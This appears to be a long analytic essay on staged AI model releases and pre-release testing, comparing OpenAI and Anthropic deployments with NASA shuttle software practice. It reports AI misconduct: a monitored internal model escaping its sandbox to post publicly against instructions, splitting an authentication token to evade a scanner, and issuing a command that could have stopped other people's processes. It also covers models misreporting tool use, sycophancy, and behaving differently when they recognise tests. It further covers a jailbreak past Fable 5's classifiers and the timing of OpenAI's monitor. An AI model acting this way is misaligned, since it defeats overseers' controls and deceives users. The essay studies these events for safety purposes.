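OpenAI could not have reversed any of the four steps, because each one put copies of the model's weights on other people's computers. Waiting was also becoming less useful. By August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Brown University had published a similar model. Other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

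### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution." Miles Brundage, the second-named author of the 2019 report, objected. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage called the launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also disputed OpenAI's suggestion that any of this caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap.

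The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI said it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, which a persuasive text generator could cause however gradually AI progressed. The documents also show that the company treated the later stages as undecided. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could change its plan for the largest model, but it did not say how bad either would have to be.

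OpenAI's claim about the outcome is better supported, because the feared wave of misuse had not appeared by the end of the nine months. But that doesn't make the caution a mistake. In the worked example of a model that a developer can never withdraw, a trial was worth running even though there was a 95% chance that the model had no flaw to find. Programmers and writers also lost fairly little by waiting in 2019, since they could already use the smaller versions.

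Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. GPT-2's release fits that description poorly, because OpenAI released a new size only about every three months, and each was two to three times as large as the one before.

### From publishing weights to hosting

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its next model, GPT-3, as a hosted service, which let it monitor how people used the model and cut off their access. It later wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most" (OpenAI). This is one of the better arguments for learning by release, since in 2019 the company had been searching forums for the kinds of misuse it already expected, which is a poor way to find unexpected ones.

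A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but this works only if the weights stay secret in the meantime. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version came out.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had gone undetected for 16 years, even though automated tools had tested the line of code containing it five million times.

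Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers got anything similar, which it thought might happen within 6 to 12 months. The first stage was therefore supposed to make the next one safer, as well as teach Anthropic something.

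By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic itself had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in those projects as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged that 91% were real and 62% were of high or critical severity.

Repairing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. That figure slightly understates progress, because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. With Mythos Preview, the hard part had shifted from finding flaws to checking and fixing them.

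Anthropic changed the programme in response. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations, many from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as water and healthcare. It also said the company would steadily shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. This is among the best documented examples from the 2019 to 2026 stages of a developer changing what it did next because of what it had learned.

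The programme was less useful for measuring how much the model improved on its predecessors. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even a 3-month lead is a real jump.

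Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations tracked by Epoch AI reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main practical advantage might be that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

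Anthropic could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the money by giving some partners an older model and the same budget. It had a good reason not to, because that would have slowed down the repairs, but without the comparison it is unclear how much each contributed.

Who picks the early users also matters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that outside auditors might fear losing their access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the auditors. Anthropic chose its own partners, paid for much of their use and published a summary of their results. The curl maintainers' blunt verdict shows that unflattering results can still be published, but one case is little evidence of how often they go unpublished.

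### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms. The public received Claude Fable 5, which has cybersecurity safeguards. Existing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with those safeguards lifted.

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation. When one flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

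The partners' experience showed little about whether these safeguards would hold, because the partners were defenders whom Anthropic had invited to use the abilities that the classifiers block. Evidence about attackers had to come from people simulating attacks. Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

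In April Anthropic had also sensibly planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model, where mistakes would be less dangerous. But when it announced Fable 5, the company described the model's classifiers only as an extension of earlier work and didn't explain what it had learned from running them on Opus.

The timing is harder to follow. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like this, and on 2 June it repeated that it had yet to develop them. A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic may have been finishing its tests when it published the 2 June post. It also seems to have lowered one of its requirements. In that post it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it released were strong but, by its own account, too broad. They blocked most questions about biology, including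 many harmless ones.

Lowering that requirement was reasonable because a classifier that blocks too little may let someone get help with a weapon. If it blocks too much, a student gets a worse answer about cell division, and Anthropic can correct the classifier later.

Anthropic corrected this on 7 August with an update that, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define a harmful request, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. The published details show a real improvement between versions, but they don't show that the public release caused it, because the company credits expert review, which could have taken place before launch.

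Anthropic hosts the model, so it can end access at any time. It did so in June, when a Commerce Department ban on foreign users, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), effectively forced it to. But people who have already used the model to find a flaw will still know about it. Although the programme is meant to give defenders this knowledge, an attacker who gets past the classifiers for an afternoon could also gain it, and would keep it after Anthropic closed the account.

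### GPT-5.6 and the government's two weeks

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released all three sizes of GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners, because the US government had asked it to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

It is unclear who controlled the rollout of GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A White House official later told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was up to the companies.

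OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a clear purpose for the preview, which was to learn whether the strong safeguards the company had added got in the way of legitimate work by blocking harmless requests or making users wait. A small group of trusted customers can find that out in two weeks. OpenAI used automated attacks and outside experts to test whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, since trusted customers can't show that.

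In the announcement, OpenAI did not name any result that would have delayed the wider release. It had already said it expected to release the models broadly "in the coming weeks", and it set the date for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. By that account, the tests and talks persuaded officials, and it is hard to tell whether the partners' experience made a difference.

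OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected that it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. That objection would be fair for a long delay, but this one lasted 13 days and did little harm. Because OpenAI hosts the models, it could still have withdrawn them if the preview had gone badly.

### A version that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the model in late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

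No outside customer had the model, so OpenAI had nothing to recall, and customers kept using their existing models. This was the kind of retreat that Gilb recommended, and it meant a delay for OpenAI. NASA had made the same choice in August 1984, when it postponed a launch after a hardware test.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but a later version number does not show that OpenAI corrected the fault. The best evidence would be both models' results on the same alignment tests and an account of what OpenAI changed in training. Without that account, a better score could also mean that the newer model had become better at recognising tests.

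The episode shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release, which the stages of GPT-2 and the GPT-5.6 preview can't show because OpenAI went ahead each time.

### Eight weeks then and now

IBM's iterations of the shuttle software averaged about eight weeks. Some intervals in AI are similar. Fable 5 came nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and its new biology classifier came a little over eight weeks after that.

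| | Who had it first | Time to the next stage | What changed in between | Could the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle software | Laboratories and simulators | About eight weeks | The software itself | Yes, until launch |
| GPT-2 | Everyone, starting with the smallest size | About three months | A detector and documentation | No |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Nine weeks to Fable 5 | A newer model, new classifiers and more help with repairs | Access, but not knowledge of flaws |
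| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | 13 days | Government tests and talks | Access only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside | OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI released a later version instead | Nothing to take back |

The similarity is misleading because Anthropic's nine weeks ended with the public using the model. After eight weeks, a new version of the shuttle software went only to a simulator, and years passed before a crew flew with it.

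NASA froze the flight version of the shuttle software and then checked that version. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview for nine weeks, but the public then got a different model, which Anthropic described as comparable or somewhat stronger. Because the audience and the model changed at the same time, it would have been hard to tell whether new users or new abilities had caused any problem that appeared in June.

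A stage needs to last long enough for the developer to learn what the stage is meant to show. Two weeks is long enough to find out that a safeguard annoys customers, but far too short to find out whether maintainers can repair thousands of flaws. Anthropic reports that a single serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

Developers are also much vaguer than NASA about what they have learned from a stage. Anthropic wrote in June that Project Glasswing had "taught us a great deal" about handling dangerous new abilities, and OpenAI ended its GPT-5.6 announcement by saying it looked forward to learning from the preview. Neither statement names a fault or a correction. OpenAI was more specific about an internal trial that summer, in which it paused a model, built new tests from the model's failures and then restored limited access.

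After a preview, an AI company could publish discrepancy reports like the shuttle's, listing the faults users found, the changes it made and the results of retesting. Anthropic's patching figures come closest, but they count faults in other people's software.

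## How well testing before release predicts what a model will do

IBM's verifiers tested the shuttle software against requirements that Rockwell had already written. AI developers can write requirements for some behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon, but they discover many of a frontier model's abilities only by testing it after training.

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, to see how well it could hack. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for this ability. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had to test the model it had trained to learn what it could do, and early results were strong enough that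 the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

Each increment of the shuttle software added functions that someone had chosen, so IBM could concentrate its tests on the approved changes. Training changes numbers throughout an AI model, and nobody can match most of them to particular functions. If a developer trains a new version to fix software bugs more reliably, the model may also get better at exploiting bugs, because both tasks involve finding them, and worse at admitting that a fix didn't work. The developer will learn of these side effects only if it tests for them.

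### From no successes to all of them

The UK's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security than the earlier network and lacked the weak route that the institute had planted there for models to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in during every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest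 cyber test in five hours*.

| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that had watched its customers use Sol for those four months would have learned a lot about Sol but seen no example of this ability.

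The test is limited evidence about real attacks. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching for intruders, and that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a real company's network from outside or stay there unnoticed.

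The models also had no internet access, which made the test harder, and the institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It thought Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, in which case the gap between versions is smaller than it looks.

A test that counts only complete attacks can exaggerate an improvement too. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and one failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 4% of its attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time will finish about 74%. Real models can retry a failed step, but the same effect applies to any long task.

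Separate tasks give a better idea of the underlying change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top tier. This is still a very large step for one version, but whether the whole attack works matters more to the owner of a network.

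Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that staff had expected the Zero Energy range "to hold for a lot longer" before models solved it. Professional testers could measure a new version well once they had it, but they had not been able to predict its performance well from the previous version. Two models have now succeeded on the range every time, so it will be much less useful for measuring how far the next one has advanced.

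### Putting a model to work inside the company

A model that can break into a network won't necessarily try to when someone asks it for something else. Developers have to learn about such tendencies by watching the model work. In July 2026 OpenAI described doing this with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Some employees used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed.

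In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which told entrants to post on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, prevented it from posting there. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and posted the result.

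In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it used an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. OpenAI's controls had checked actions one at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself.

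OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. Engineers then recreated some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

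This is the closest AI counterpart to the shuttle's iterations before its first flight. OpenAI knew who had the model, could stop them using it, and corrected the model and its tests before letting anyone resume. But it published no failure counts from before and after the corrections, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model improved. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model does not always retry a bad action when the situation is recreated, which could make the safeguards look better than they are.

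One of the "low-severity" misses is not very reassuring, because the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, including any work other people were running there. The command timed out before it took effect. The shuttle's crew had similar luck in June 1984, when an engine problem stopped a launch that nobody yet knew was dangerous.

OpenAI concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment. The episode supports limited internal use, because ordinary work exposed failures that the tests had missed. It supports public release much less strongly, since OpenAI found these failures without releasing the model to the public.

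### Replaying old conversations

Employees ask a model for different things than the public does, so OpenAI has developed a way to estimate before release how a new model would behave with ordinary users. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) outlines the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the details.

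Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to work out the interest on a loan. OpenAI removes details that could identify the person, deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has the candidate model, GPT-5.4, write a new one. Another model checks the new answer for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. If 12 in 100,000 answers produced this way contain that lie, OpenAI predicts the same rate after release. It can later run the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 to check the prediction.

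Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and finalised the predictions before looking at the real rates. They had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, so this was not quite a forecast made before release. Across the models they studied, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or just under 7.

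The method was good at predicting whether problems would become more or less common. Among types of banned content whose rates changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7.

Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Many of the rates hardly changed, which favours that assumption. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, but 8 out of 11 is a modest lead.

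The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulation and OpenAI's live service, and say they have since corrected the main one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Predictions for later models could test that explanation.

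Calculator hacking also provided the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later simulation on older conversations showed that the method would have exposed it before release. Williams and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence, because it involves one fairly common behaviour.

Rare failures are much harder to find. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including one. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily, on average.

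The old conversations also contain only what people asked of an older model. If a new model can work alone for a week, people will give it week-long jobs, and last month's conversations will include few of those. Williams and colleagues warn that their results should not reassure anyone about step changes in what models can do. The method would therefore have been a poor way to predict Astra's success on Zero Energy. The main study also left out business customers, software made by outside programmers, and OpenAI's coding tool.

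Testing long tasks is also difficult because an untested model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the systems, and tried this on about 120,000 records of employees' coding work. Another model was then given pairs of real and imitated records and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original code and examples of real responses, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

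Despite its limits, deployment simulation is among the best arguments for iterative release, because each released model supplies realistic tests for the next. It works only for a developer that hosts its models and can keep the conversations. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough outside check.

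### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often showed that a record came from a test.

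Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of the two. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' families, the newest model did best.

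Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Anthropic changed the model's awareness and observed the effect. It suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

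The experiments do not all agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Both results can be true, because a model may act on something it never writes down, or mention a test after it has already settled on an answer.

A model's behavior in a test also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. Li and colleagues likewise warn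 that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Testers cannot simply measure a model's awareness of being tested and subtract its effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. Telling a model that it is deployed may not help much either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that gives a particular marker when a prompt seems to be a test. Telling the model that the prompt was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

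*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was better than publishing a reassuring result the evaluator did not trust, but it left the developer without the outside check it had sought.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when it passes a test of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have faked the hacking ability it used to break into Zero Energy. A failure is less conclusive, because the model might have held back or needed a better prompt. Good behaviour in a safety test is less conclusive for the same reasons. Tests before release are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs evidence that it is safe.

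### Internal use is exposure too

Keeping a model inside the company reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but the model may still affect people outside the company. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its contest method on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

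On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its development because of this kind of risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and to the evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that building and testing a model inside the company becomes more dangerous as the model's abilities increase.

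OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks, and behavior that scores well becomes more likely. A model learning to use software this way may be running its own code on the company's machines. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around those machines and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

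OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The two limits total an hour, which is how long the long-running model needed to get out of its sandbox, so the monitor has to detect an attempt early.

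Outside testing carries similar risks. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An independent testing company had misconfigured something, which let the model reach the internet. Cutting off internet access, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy, makes a test less realistic but much safer.

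These risks are rarely a good reason to skip a trial. In the worked example of a model that nobody can withdraw, the trial itself was assumed to do no harm. If a flawed model could cause harm during the trial, releasing at once would be the better choice only if that harm exceeded about 39 units, nearly four periods' worth of harm from public use. A trial inside a well-guarded company should do far less harm than that, unless the model escapes the company's control.

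Pausing training was also easier for OpenAI than withdrawing a released model would have been, because no customers depended on models still in training.

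## Cases in which an AI model was withdrawn or replaced

Companies have withdrawn hosted models after releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o with an earlier one within days. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two strongest models in an evening. Both companies still controlled the weights, so withdrawing the models was technically fairly easy. It was harder to notice the fault in time and decide whether it justified a withdrawal.

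### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an update meant to improve its personality. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later and was much more useful.

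During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting the flattery. Two apparently harmless changes had similarly combined to stop the first shuttle launch.

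Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from users, and it relied on the users' results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

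The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model partly to earn them. If flattery wins approval, it will look like an improvement in any trial that measures approval. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI had a clear measure of success, which Gilb wanted for every step, but approval was the wrong thing to measure.

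Users helped expose the problem after launch, when OpenAI looked at what they were saying as well as how they voted. By Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and this change quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

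The update was therefore in use for up to five days. OpenAI took more than three of those days to discover the problem, so a test for sycophancy would have helped more than a faster rollback.

The rollback was complete, because OpenAI returned every user to the earlier version. It had no copies to recall, and flattery is not a capability it needed to keep from rivals. But the rollback could not reverse decisions people had already made on the model's advice, such as quitting a job. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if the model's encouragement had led one in 100,000 of them to make a decision they regretted, that would be 5,000 people.

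OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even if the model's test results were good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' judgment and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

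This second account is much closer to a shuttle discrepancy report than the vague statements that followed the 2026 previews are. In it, OpenAI named the fault, the tests that missed it and the corrections it planned. But OpenAI wrote the account within a week of the rollback, so it is evidence of what the company learned but not of whether the new process worked.

### Removing a model that people relied on

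OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. It made the change because it thought GPT-5 was better, not in response to a new fault in GPT-4o.

Many users objected to the removal of GPT-4o. Some had built their work around it, and others wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could have the model back, and it returned that month. Altman later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on, and that some people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

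OpenAI had some warning of this. In its May account of the sycophancy problem, it had described people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" as one of its biggest lessons. It applied that lesson to testing new models but apparently not to removing old ones.

At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, although given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but they had two weeks' notice and OpenAI kept to its date. OpenAI at first kept the model available to programmers.

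OpenAI was able to bring GPT-4o back in August because it had kept the weights. This was a rollback in the strict sense, and it corrected the mistake of withdrawing the model. The retirement in February ended the service but did not reverse anything that had happened while it was running. If a user had come to depend on the model in an unhealthy way, losing it may have left them worse off for a time.

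The protests are weak evidence about how many people were attached to GPT-4o, because people who didn't mind its removal had no reason to post about it. They are better evidence that withdrawing a model can create problems for a company. OpenAI reversed a decision about its main product within about a day, even though the dispute was only about which model people preferred. If a company had to withdraw a popular model because of a serious fault that most users had never seen, it would face the same anger and would also have to explain the danger. It could not satisfy users by keeping the old version available, because that version would have the fault.

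### How fast Anthropic's models went offline

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The US government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same, but officials believed it unlocked dangerous abilities, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Commerce Department then sent a letter barring every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company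 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Several independent records show how long it took to suspend access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the letter. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserve the service notices from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 the message "hi" about once a minute until the model stopped answering.

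| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government phones and gives Anthropic 90 minutes, according to a company source |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access everywhere |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison for the last time |
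| 9:59 pm | Willison's next message fails, and the error notice recommends Claude Opus 4.8 |

Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, and almost nine hours after the phone call. The script recorded only Willison's access, so other customers may have lost theirs earlier or later. But at least one customer could still use the model more than an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension. A government that wants to know when a model has gone offline should test it, as Willison did.

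Even so, the withdrawal was very fast for a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. NASA could ground a shuttle just by not launching it, but Anthropic had to stop a service while people were using it, with help from other companies that hosted it.

### What happened to customers

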